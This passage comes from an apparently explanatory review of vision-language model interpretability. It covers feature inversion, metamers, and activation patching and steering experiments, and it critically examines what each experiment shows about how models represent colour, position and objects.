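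The paper's formula makes the same addition to every token, so the addition can't itself indicate which object is on the left. The corrected answers must depend on differences that already existed between the tokens. For those questions, the information about position was probably there and the model failed to use it properly. Gemma made a similar kind of error when prompted to reason step by step. Asked about a bird's position, its reasoning placed a giraffe above the bird, but its answer was "above".

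Interference between similar objects may explain why retrieval fails. When Haputhanthri and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find a target such as a green T among many letters, the model attended more to letters that shared the target's colour or shape than to other letters. With a compositional code, a green L partly matches the search for a green T. People can avoid such interference by attending to one object at a time. Some VLMs learn to do something similar by *pointing*, which means writing the coordinates of each object before answering.

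In Molmo-7B, a model trained to point, attention followed the objects as the model wrote their coordinates, most closely in layer 19. Replacing one object's attention pattern with that of an object later in the sequence made the model write the later object's coordinates and continue from there, skipping the ones in between. When the replacement pattern came from an earlier object, the model went on to the objects it hadn't yet covered rather than starting again from the earlier one, so some internal state must record which objects it has already pointed to.

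Pointing also helped models that learned it through further training. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to answer directly, and another learned to point to each object, name its colour and shape, and then answer. Both learned to find a single target, but only the pointing version still did well when the image contained more targets, which should have made the task easier. For counting, the training images contained at most ten objects. On larger numbers, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero, while the pointing version continued to do well. The pointing version's training included the objects' colours and shapes as well as their coordinates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pointing.

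If a model handles objects one at a time, the state at the position where it writes its answer may bind red to the mug at one step and blue to the bowl at another, without representing both at once. A content specification for that state has to include the step.

A description also has to name the position and layer, because a retrieval failure can produce a false representation at a later position. Suppose the tokens over the mug represent it as red, but the last position retrieves the colour of a blue bowl instead. By layer 27, the state at the last position may represent the mug as blue, and the model answers "blue". "The model represents the mug as blue" would then be true of that state but not of the states over the mug.

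## Reconstructed images and images the model cannot tell apart

A description in words can leave out the exact shade of the mug or the curve of its handle. *Feature inversion* avoids this by turning a state back into an image. But an image has a colour at every pixel, so a reconstruction of our photograph will show a shade for the mug and a pattern for the table even if the state contained neither.

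### Two ways to invert a state

The older method searches for an image. Write Φ(x) for the state that an image x produces, and h for the state we want to understand. The search usually starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels of x to reduce

‖Φ(x) − h‖² + λR(x),

while the model's weights stay fixed. The first term measures the mismatch between the two states. R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, such as speckled ones, and λ sets how much that matters.

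Jensen (2026), in *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, used a search like this on DINOv3, an encoder that summarises an image in 384 numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so almost any summary matches very many images. From the summary of an alpine photograph, Jensen recovered mountains, snow and a lake, but repeated runs gave different pictures, often with objects misplaced or duplicated. The search needed a smoothness penalty and a requirement that cropped versions of the image match too. Without such constraints, the search tends to produce fine-grained noise that matches the summary.

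The other method trains a network G to output the image when given the state. If training minimises the average of ‖x − G(h)‖², the best possible G returns the average of all the training images that share the state:

G(h) = E[x | h].

Suppose a state encodes that there is a mug but not its colour. If half the mugs in the training images are pure red, (1, 0, 0), and half are pure blue, (0, 0, 1), the reconstructed mug will be purple, (0.5, 0, 0.5). If nine in ten are red, it will be (0.9, 0, 0.1), which looks red. A viewer would probably conclude that the state contains the colour, although the red came from the training images. An image generator trained to produce realistic pictures could make this worse, because it would usually output a pure red mug.

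### What a detector and a classifier keep

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained a small network for each stage of a model to reconstruct the previous stage's state, then chained these networks back to the pixels. For DETR, an object detector, this used 96 million parameters, compared with 358 million for separate networks running from each stage to the image. They mainly compared DETR with ViT, an image classifier.

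| Stage | Mean squared error | What the reconstructions show |
|---|---|---|
| DETR, convolutional backbone | 0.019 | Layout and colours, with some blur |
| DETR, encoder | 0.046 | Unusual colours fade |
| DETR, decoder | 0.094 | Typical colours, shapes and poses; some objects missing |
| ViT, patch embedding | 0.0002 | Almost the original image |
| ViT, encoder | 0.009 | Shape, layout and colour, with less fine detail |

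The two models' errors come from different sets of photographs, but the reconstructions differ in the same way when both models receive the same picture.

A single network that reconstructed the pixels from DETR's decoder had a lower error, 0.064, but its images were greyer and less recognisable. We would expect this from averaging, since guessing grey keeps the error low when the state doesn't determine the colour.

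Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects in photographs. A stop sign recoloured green was still green when they reconstructed it from DETR's backbone, but red from the decoder. A giraffe in greyscale came out yellow. Reconstructions from ViT kept the altered colours throughout. Recolouring whole images lowered ViT's accuracy but left DETR's performance unchanged.

Rathjens and colleagues conclude that DETR moves towards prototypical representations of objects. It is less clear that its decoder states represent the green stop sign as red. The states may contain no colour information, in which case the inverting networks would supply red because nearly all the stop signs they learned from were red. Training with other measures of image similarity produced the same colour shifts, but those networks learned from the same photographs. DETR outputs only boxes and categories, and recolouring didn't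 affect its performance, so there is little evidence that any part of the model treats the sign as red. It seems simpler to suppose that the states don't record its colour. Similarly, when the reconstruction gave a suit to a man wearing a tie, the inverting networks may have supplied the suit.

The researchers also examined 200 detection errors. In 92 of 100 cases where DETR missed an object, the object visibly faded from stage to stage. In 97 of 100 false detections, features of the wrong category appeared. The last stage contains only DETR's predicted boxes and category scores, so if DETR wrongly predicts a stop sign, the reconstruction from that stage will almost certainly show one. Wrong features that appear at earlier stages are better evidence about where the error began.

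Reconstructions from DETR still drifted towards typical colours and shapes after the researchers retrained it as a classifier, but less so when they removed the later blocks of its convolutional backbone. VLMs usually have vision transformers as encoders, so the ViT results probably apply to them better. When the researchers replaced a fifth of ViT's tokens with noise, the damage stayed in the matching patches of the reconstruction, even after the noise had passed through the whole encoder. In that model, at least, a token's place in the grid is a good guide to which part of the image it represents.

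### From the encoder to the last layer of a VLM

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reconstruct images from the states of encoders that VLMs use. SigLIP2's states gave better reconstructions than SigLIP's at every resolution tested. The two encoders have the same architecture, but SigLIP2's training adds captioning and tasks based on the image alone. Higher resolutions also gave better reconstructions, although at every resolution the state has exactly as many numbers as the image (for example, 14 × 14 × 768 = 224 × 224 × 3). The size of a state is therefore a poor guide to how much of the image it preserves.

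They then looked for a matrix Q that would change a patch's vector f in the same way as swapping the image's red and blue channels. Swapping twice restores the image, so they required QQ = I, and they also required Q to preserve lengths. Reconstructions from Qf looked nearly identical to reconstructions of images whose channels had been swapped. Applying Q to the vectors from our photograph should therefore produce a reconstruction with a blue mug and a red bowl. The reconstruction network was trained without Q, so this is good evidence that the encoder stores colour in a regular way, but it doesn't show that a language model uses that colour information.

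The connector may lose some of what the encoder preserves. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recover the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. In one example, LLaVA misread a number in a photograph, and several of the patches containing the answer were among the hardest to recover. The researchers also compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector. For Qwen2.5-VL, only about 10 per cent of the neighbours stayed the same. But its recall in a search for similar bird photographs rose from 11.7 to 26.4 per cent after the connector, so a change of neighbours is not evidence of lost information.

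In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images from the visual tokens at the last layer of three VLMs' language models. The test pictures showed animals with the wrong number of legs, and the VLMs answered almost no questions about them correctly. Two people counted the legs in each reconstruction. The altered number survived in 93.4 per cent of reconstructions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8 per cent from each of the other two models. In smaller tests, altered colours survived in 94 to 98 per cent of cases and altered sizes in 92 to 98 per cent. Fine texture was mostly lost.

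This is stronger evidence than the red stop sign. The reconstruction network was trained only on real photographs, which biased it toward the normal number of legs, so the extra leg must have come from the visual tokens.

The model can't use the information in the visual tokens at the last layer, because no later layer reads them, but that information must also have been present at earlier layers.

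*Seeing or Knowing?* concludes that the models fail to use visual evidence they have. But for leg counts, the model may have failed to count the legs, rather than having counted them and not used the result. A reconstruction can show five legs for people to count because five groups of tokens each encode a leg, even if no state represents the number five.

### Different images, the same state

If we remove R(x) from the search, it can return any image that produces the state, however strange. *Metamers* are physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. *MAME* (2025) gives the example of human colour vision, in which lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical.

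Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for image classifiers. They started from white noise and adjusted it until the model's activity at a chosen stage closely matched its activity for a natural image. They kept a metamer only if the match was much better than for random pairs of images and the model put the metamer and the natural image in the same category. People then chose one of 16 categories for each image. Many metamers from the last stages looked like noise. People did little better than guessing on metamers from these stages, although the models recognised them as well as they recognised the originals.

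Models trained without category labels gave similar results. Adding a smoothness assumption to the search made one model's metamers easier to recognise, so an inverted image can look natural partly because of that assumption.

Later work suggests that many of these blind spots are specific to particular models. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that late-stage metamers of single networks, now including a vision transformer, remain unrecognisable, but images matched to several convolutional networks at once can look natural. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues made 9,000 metamers for models that predict brain activity (*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, 2026). The average mismatch was 0.09 for models from the family used to make the metamer and 0.41 for other families,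 on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images.

Metamers limit what a state can represent. Suppose a photograph of an intact mug and a photograph of the same mug with a chipped rim produce exactly the same state h. Every decoder and every later layer that receives only h will then give the same output for both, so h can't represent the mug as chipped in one case and intact in the other. We can't tell from the match alone whether h leaves the rim's condition open or represents the rim as intact in both cases, which would be wrong for the chipped mug.

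In a VLM, two images can have matching visual tokens at layer 20 and still lead to different answers, because the text positions may have picked up the difference at an earlier layer. To show that the answer can't depend on the chip, we would need to match the states at every position in that layer, or all the visual tokens where they enter the language model. For the second option in Qwen3-VL, we would also have to match the encoder features that the model adds at the next few layers. Real matches are only approximate, and a later layer could amplify a small remaining difference.

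### Pairs that are close but not identical

Natural photographs that people can easily tell apart make more useful tests than noise. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose DINOv2 embeddings had one below 0.6. They asked VLMs about the visible differences, such as which way a dog was facing, and the models often failed.

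These "CLIP-blind" pairs support a weaker conclusion than true metamers. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.95 still differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.32, about a third of their length, so a later layer may be able to use the difference. The similarity also compares only CLIP's summaries of the whole images, while VLMs generally receive the separate patch vectors. As the binding probes showed, patch vectors can preserve differences that a pooled vector loses.

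*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) shows that CLIP registers the difference between real objects and look-alikes but often fails to use it. The researchers subtracted the average vector for real objects from the average for look-alikes in each category, then averaged the results over the other categories to get one direction. Using this direction improved image searches and changed captions in consistent ways. If a cardboard cut-out of our mug looked slightly different from the real one, CLIP's vector might therefore reflect that difference even if CLIP matched both to "a mug".

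### False content or no content

An *adversarial image* contains a small change, usually invisible to people, that alters a model's output. With metamers, the model misses a difference that people notice. Making a model more resistant to adversarial changes doesn't reliably fix both problems. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but among 25 models trained this way, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness to adversarial changes and how recognisable the models' metamers were.

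Suppose an adversarial change to our photograph makes a VLM call the mug a bowl. The altered states over the mug might closely match those that ordinary photographs of bowls produce. If those states represent a bowl in the ordinary photographs, they presumably do so here too, and so misrepresent the mug. Alternatively, the altered states might be unlike those from any ordinary photograph, and later layers might output "bowl" only because they have to output something. The answer would then be wrong even though no earlier state represented a bowl.

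More questions can help to separate these cases. If the model's answers consistently fit a bowl, for example that the object has no handle and would suit soup, this is evidence that the state has false content. If the model calls the object a bowl, then gives it a handle, and then calls it a shoe when we rephrase the question, the state probably has no settled content. A probe or lens can't decide this alone, because most return an output even for a random state, so we also need to check how close the altered state is to states from ordinary photographs.

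By this test, a noise image that is a metamer of our photograph is a good candidate for misrepresentation. If the match is close enough at every position, the model will answer every later question as if the mug were there. The disjunction problem remains, though, because someone could describe the content as "a mug or this kind of noise".

Visual illusions allow a more controlled test. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. A VLM might answer that the lines are equal because its training data described the illusion, so its answer reveals little about its visual states. It would be better to train a probe for length on plain lines, so that it can't learn to undo the illusion, and then apply it to lines with arrowheads. We could then adjust one line until the probe's estimates for the two were equal. If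 this took about the same adjustment in many drawings, and the model's answers about unfamiliar versions shifted by a similar amount, the states would probably misrepresent length. If the probe's errors varied at random, the arrowheads might only have made its output unreliable.

Whether some illusions count as errors depends on what we take the internal state to represent. In Edward Adelson's checker-shadow picture, two squares have the same grey pixels, but one looks lighter because it appears to lie in shadow. A state that represents this square as a lighter surface correctly describes the depicted board but not the pixels.

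## Changing internal states and watching the answer

Probes, lenses, sparse features and reconstructions show what an outside tool can recover from a state. Researchers test whether a VLM uses that information by changing the state and checking whether the answer changes.

### Three kinds of edit

*Ablation* removes information. It replaces a state with one that carries nothing about the particular picture, usually an average over many other pictures. For a chosen set S of visual tokens,

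h_i′ = h̄ if i is in S, and h_i′ = h_i otherwise.

*Activation patching*, which the binding experiments used, instead puts in the state from another run, for example on a different photograph.

*Steering* moves a state along a direction d:

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength. The direction is often a difference between two averages, such as the average state for blue things minus the average for red things.

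If ablating an internal state changes the model's answer, something in that state mattered, but it may be hard to say what. Patching in the state from a second photograph is a stricter test because we can predict the particular new answer it should produce.

### Patching in a blue mug

Suppose we have a second photograph that differs from ours only in that the mug is blue. We ask "What colour is the mug?" about both, and continue only if the model answers both correctly. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same filter to photographs and their mirror images. Then:

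1. Run the model on the blue-mug photograph and store the twenty or so visual tokens over the mug after layer 10.
2. Run it on the original photograph up to the same layer, and replace the tokens over the mug with the stored ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and record the output scores for "red" and "blue".

Let Δ be the score for "red" minus the score for "blue". In a made-up example, Δ is 4 for the original photograph, −5 for the blue-mug photograph and −2 for the patched run. The answer has changed to "blue", and the patch has produced

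(4 − (−2)) / (4 − (−5)) = 67 per cent

of the full effect. The remaining third could come from tokens beside the mug, since the encoder mixes information between positions, or from text positions that had already picked up "red" in the first ten layers. Patching at a much later layer should have less effect, because by then the last position has read the colour. In Qwen3-VL, patching at the language model's input might also have less effect, because the next few layers add more encoder features from the original photograph.

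The patched run mixes states from two pictures, as *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) points out about a similar swap. That paper includes two useful controls. One swaps in states computed from the same image, which should change nothing, and in 59 runs it never did. The other swaps in states from an image with an irrelevant change, which for us could be a photograph with a different plate.

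Some researchers restore information instead. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time and measures how much of Δ returns.

Patching also works for relations between objects. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) reports that patching the visual tokens best restores the original answer when two objects swap places between images, while patching the words that name the objects works best when the question reverses their roles. Researchers have also patched between pictures of objects in normal and altered colours, such as yellow and blue bananas, to study conflicts between a picture and what the model has learned.

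### Removing an object's tokens

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, replaced some of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens with an average token. They used only images in which the model stopped identifying the object once noise covered it, so that it couldn't simply guess from the surroundings. They then counted how many correct identifications became wrong:

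| Tokens replaced | Describing the image | "Is there a …?" | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object and its neighbours (33 on average) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| The 40 most influential by a gradient measure | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 at random | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages in the first two columns are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they seem to come from only about forty images. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, gave similar results, with 83, 86 and 96 per cent in the top row. So information about an object seems to be mostly at or next to the object's own positions.

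Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, also asked models to draw a box around the object. When they removed the object's tokens from InternVL3.5-8B, its success at drawing boxes fell from 73 to 11 per cent, and at naming objects from 83 to 33 per cent. Copying randomly chosen object tokens into a ring around the object made the predicted box grow to match.

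They conclude that the tokens mark out an object's extent largely regardless of how they are arranged inside it. When they shuffled the tokens within the object, LLaVA's boxes barely changed, but InternVL's success fell from 73 to 38 per cent, which fits the conclusion less well. The shuffling did not affect naming in either model.

An object's visual tokens can matter greatly for one task but hardly at all for another. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one of two objects from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual tokens. The model's success at drawing a box around that object fell from 85 to 20 per cent, but its accuracy on questions about how the two objects were arranged fell only from 96 to 95 per cent. They conclude that the model doesn't need precise locations to judge spatial relations. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B add little, because it scored 25 per cent on these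 four-option questions even before the edit, no better than guessing.

The Qwen result has other possible explanations. If we removed the mug from our photograph, the bowl would still be right of centre, and its position suggests that the other object is on the left. The patch of average tokens might also show where the mug had been. Removing both objects, or moving the bowl to the centre, would help test these explanations.

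### Erasing one concept from every token

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, edited all the visual tokens but removed only one direction from them. They took the language model's state t for the object's name and computed

h′ = h − α (h · t / ‖t‖²) t

for every visual token with a positive h · t. This removed 83 to 86 per cent of the objects that two VLMs had invented from their captions, but only 7 to 16 per cent of the objects that were really there. They suggest that the visual tokens represent invented objects more weakly.

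With α = 1, the edit removes the component along t exactly. The LLaVA experiments used α = 3.5, which reverses the component to −2.5 times its original value, so the edited state may be unlike any the model normally reaches. The model may still use its visual tokens despite the low rate for real objects, because the tokens may carry information about a real object in many directions, and the state for its name may capture only one of them.

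### Turning red into blue

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, exchanged one colour for another. With directions v_red and v_blue of length 1, they changed every visual token to

h′ = h − (h · v_red) v_red + (h · v_red) v_blue.

If v_red = (1, 0), v_blue = (0, 1) and h = (3, 0.5), the edit moves the red component of 3 to blue, so the new state is (0, 3.5). Tokens with a larger red component change more, and a token with no red component stays the same.

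The test used 60 photographs and directions learned from simple synthetic images. With directions computed from average states, three VLMs answered with the new colour 85 to 96 per cent of the time. With directions taken from probes, two of the three did so only 3.7 per cent of the time. A direction that detects red well may therefore work poorly for changing what the model does with red.

A stricter test on synthetic scenes used directions for whole objects, such as "red square". To pass, the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and still report a third object correctly. The averaged directions passed 78 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 75 per cent for Gemma 3 12B and 36 per cent for InternVL2.5-8B.

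### Directions that change during visual training

Many of a VLM's directions come from its language model, so a direction that affects its answers may have little to do with vision. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar et al., 2026) introduces MMDiff, a method for finding directions that visual training has altered. MMDiff starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original language model and continues training it on the VLM's states at text positions. Each feature then has two directions, one from before this continued training and one from after.

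They keep features whose directions rotated most and that are active when the model sees images. From these, they select features that respond more often to a particular kind of question, such as spatial ones, and that stay active when a neutral prompt replaces the question. To test a feature, they remove its direction v from the text positions at every layer:

h′ = h − (h · v) v.

For PaliGemma 2, removing one of the top ten spatial features reduced accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 12.3 percentage points and accuracy on general questions by 0.1 points. The largest drop, 30.6 points, came from removing a feature for "right side of". Removing random features from the same layers reduced accuracy by 0.5 points. When the researchers skipped the step that selects for visual training, spatial accuracy fell by 14.6 points and general accuracy by 24.4, so the features chosen without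 that step were not specific to spatial questions.

The ten features had the largest drops among many candidates, and the researchers tested each on the examples that activated it most. The average drop for random features is therefore too easy a comparison. A fairer comparison would be the ten largest drops among as many random features as there were candidates, tested in the same way.

They also removed the same ten features from a version of PaliGemma 2 without the final stage of instruction tuning, and the average drop was only about 3 points. That version already had a vision encoder and had been trained on images, so the comparison shows the effect of instruction tuning, not of visual training as a whole. MMDiff edits only text positions, so its results are about how the model handles spatial information there and can't show that the tokens over our mug represent it as being on the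 left.

### Redirecting attention

In *Gaze Heads* (2026), Gandikota and Bau changed where a model reads from. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. They then scored each of the model's 1,152 attention heads by how much attention it paid to the panel in question:

score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6,

where A_kk is the head's attention to panel k when the question is about panel k. They call the 100 highest-scoring heads, 8.7 per cent of the total, *gaze heads*.

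Next, they asked the model what was happening in the comic and prevented these heads from attending to any panel except a chosen one. Across 3,000 trials, the answer described the chosen panel 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Redirecting random heads gave 14.6 per cent, and redirecting every head made the output incoherent. When they changed the chosen panel every 50 tokens, the model's description changed to match.

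On ordinary photographs, redirecting the gaze heads to an object made the model name it 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25.9 per cent for other heads. The rate fell to 61.7 per cent for small objects. Several other VLMs have similar heads, but the success rate on the comics was only 39 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 8.3 per cent for Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suggest that the rates may be low because the developers of these two models didn't train the vision encoder along with the language model.

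If we made these heads attend to the tokens over the bowl in our photograph, the model would probably describe the bowl. This would be good evidence that the heads help select which part of the picture the model describes. It wouldn't show what those tokens represent, because the edit changes which tokens the heads attend to and adds no information about the scene.

### States the model never reaches

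An edited state may be unlike any the model produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r, and we combine the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r). The result, (r, r), is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper also found that several common methods produce unnatural states in real models. An unnatural state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate normally inactive parts of the network.

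Our blue-mug patch uses vectors that occur naturally, but the combination may be unnatural because the tokens around the blue mug still carry traces of a red one. The usual control for steering is to add a random vector of the same size at the same tokens. If random vectors also change the answer from "red" to "blue", the steering edit is probably just disrupting the model.

### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

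A random direction is unlikely to reveal a dormant pathway, because only particular directions activate it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a network with three hidden units to illustrate this. Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Unit 3 carries the input to the output.

Suppose a network's output is 2h₂ + h₃, and inputs 1 and 3 produce the hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). If we patch the first run with the second run's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, its state becomes (2, 1, 1) and its output changes from 1 to 3. Patching unit 3 would have the same effect on the output, but here the change comes through unit 2, which is always 0 without patching. Replacing all of units 1 and 2 with their values from the second run would have left the output at 1.

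A useful check is to compare patching along one direction with patching the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that, in a language model, patching one direction reduced the difference between two answers' scores by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole component increased it by 8 per cent. The check isn't decisive, because a direction that the original researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole-state patch.

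In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models so that they knew which edits succeeded through those pathways. Measuring how far an edited state was from natural ones did not reliably identify these edits, and on one task it did worse than chance. Restricting later neurons to their normal ranges worked much better, unless the hidden pathway also stayed within those ranges. When the researchers trained an edit to produce the desired answer on the task where the distance measure did worse than chance, 81 to 100 per cent of the edit's successes depended mainly on the more visible kinds of hidden pathway.

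In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits showed signs of abnormal activity in later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on one task where the edit was deliberately restricted. These are all language models, but the results are a reason to trust an edit along a trained direction less than a plain swap of internal states between two photographs.

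### A new word or a new colour?

An edit can also change the answer by inserting a word. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed the patches in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* to detect this. Each image was a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the question asked for the letter inside a particular shape. They paired the runs so that copying a location would produce a different letter from copying the answer.

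When they patched the last prompt position of Qwen3-VL-8B at layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter that its own image showed at the other run's location. With patches from layer 30 onwards, it gave the other run's letter at least 95 per cent of the time, because these patches copied the answer itself. In our example, patching the last position late enough would likewise make the model say "blue", even if nothing in the model represented a blue mug.

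It helps to ask several questions after patching the tokens over the mug. If we ask whether the mug matches the bowl, the answer should change from "no" to "yes", which wouldn't be explained by the model just becoming more likely to say "blue". The model should also still say that the mug has a handle and is on the left. Unrelated questions can reveal side effects. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that steering selected heads improved spatial answers by up to 21.3 percentage points in one test, but affected general question answering more than steering random heads did.

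Finally, we can reverse the patch by putting the red mug's tokens into the run on the blue-mug photograph. If the first patch only damaged the state and the model guessed "blue" by default, the answer should stay "blue". If the tokens carry the colour, the answer should change to "red". *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches in both directions between prompts that ask for an object's visible colour and prompts that ask for its usual colour.

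Patching in both directions still transfers everything that differs between the two mugs. If the blue mug is also darker, the model may be using brightness instead of color. A third photograph, with a red mug as dark as the blue one, would test this. If the model is using color, patching in that photograph's tokens should leave the answer at "red".

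## When the encoded scene and the answer differ

A VLM's visual tokens may still represent our red mug as red even when its answer is "blue". To find out how often errors begin in the visual states, researchers compare a model's answers with what they can decode from its visual states on the same pictures.

### Encoders that do better than their VLMs

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with their own vision encoders on six tasks that depend much more on the picture than on general knowledge. They used existing VLMs that each join one of four encoders to the language model Vicuna. The VLMs' developers had trained only the connector, so each encoder was the same inside the VLM as on its own. In the matching tasks, one image had a marked point and another had four points labelled A to D, and the VLM had to name the one that matched. To test the encoder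 alone, the researchers chose the labelled point whose patch vector was most similar to the marked point's. They also gave each VLM a blank image to see how well it did without the picture.

With DINOv2 as the encoder, the accuracies were:

| Task | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point, different view or lighting | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same part on two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
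| Parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Same art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

The VLM did worse with the picture than without it on two tasks, and about the same on two others. All four encoders did better alone than in a VLM on every task. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it was never the best VLM, so a VLM's score can be a poor measure of the quality of its visual states.

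Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause. The same readouts generally still worked on the visual tokens in the connector and the language model, so the model hadn't lost the information on the way. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. Fine-tuning the language model on 5,000 examples helped more on most tasks than fine-tuning the same number of parameters in the encoder or the connector. They conclude that the language model fails to use visual information that is easy to access. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, reach a similar conclusion about abstract reasoning by comparing VLMs with a linear classifier on the models' own visual embeddings.

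However, the encoder had an easier task than the VLM. The researchers gave the readout the positions of all five points and a rule for comparing them, while the VLM had to find the labels and work out the comparison itself. The results show that the visual tokens contained the information needed to find the match, but not that any state represented point B as the match, because the match appears only when something compares the vectors. A VLM that chooses C may therefore have failed to compare the points, rather than compared them and failed to use the result.

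### Blue bananas that models call yellow

Pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colours make errors easier to trace, because we know which wrong answer to expect. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on 493 such pictures, including a blue banana. They counted a success if the colour in the picture scored higher than the object's usual colour at the final layer. Success rates ranged from 58 per cent for InternVL2-8B to 96 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B.

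If the failures came from poor vision, a model's states should carry less evidence of blue when it answers "yellow". The researchers therefore measured the distance

‖h_blue − h_yellow‖

between the states for the blue banana and those for an ordinary one. Depending on the model, the average distance for successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for failures.

They also trained linear probes on seven of the models and measured the probes' AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A tenth of the way through the layers, the AUC was already above 0.86 for all seven models, and the probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the blue but fail in *arbitration*, meaning that what they have learned about bananas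 outweighs what is in the picture.

A distance shows that the model registered some difference between the two pictures, but not which difference. Suppose the first number in a state measures blueness and the second measures how unusual the picture looks. An ordinary banana produces (0, 1). If the blue banana produces (3, 1), the distance is 3 and the state encodes blue. If it produces (0, 4), the distance is also 3, but the state encodes only that the picture looks unusual. So even if successes and failures have equal distances, blue may be missing from the failures.

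The distances also varied more between models than the conclusion suggests. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they were 20 per cent larger for successes, a statistically significant difference. LLaVA-OneVision failed on only 22 pictures, so its lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

The probes are better evidence, but they may not have identified colours either. The paper reports one probability of "visual" for each picture, which suggests that the probes separated altered pictures from normal ones. If so, they could have relied on any trace of the editing. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. For our purposes, such a probe should be trained to detect blue in cups and cars, and then detect it in the bananas that the model calls yellow.

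Across seven models, the gap between the two colours' final scores predicted the success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.85, while the distance between states did not. The first correlation is close to circular because a success here just means that the gap is in the right direction, so we can learn little from it about where failures come from.

### What the patching adds

To test for causation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched states from the run on the ordinary banana into the run on the blue one. They chose the layer based on where "blue" typically overtakes "yellow". They tested nine models on 100 pictures each. Replacing the states at every position changed 60 to 84 per cent of all outputs from the picture's colour to the usual one, while replacing only the state at the last position changed 0 to 1 per cent.

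Patching every position is close to swapping the image, because later layers then receive the states they would have received for a yellow banana. The answer "yellow" is therefore unsurprising. Patching only some positions is more informative. Replacing only the image positions changed 51 to 84 per cent of outputs, while replacing only the text positions changed at most 2 per cent. So at that layer, most of the information that would determine the answer's colour was still at the image positions.

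None of the 900 patched runs changed from the usual colour to the picture's colour. The researchers take this as evidence that the effect runs in only one direction, but the patched states came from ordinary bananas and contained no blue to transfer. Every change they counted also started from a correct answer, so the experiment shows what the models' correct answers depend on, but little about the pictures they got wrong.

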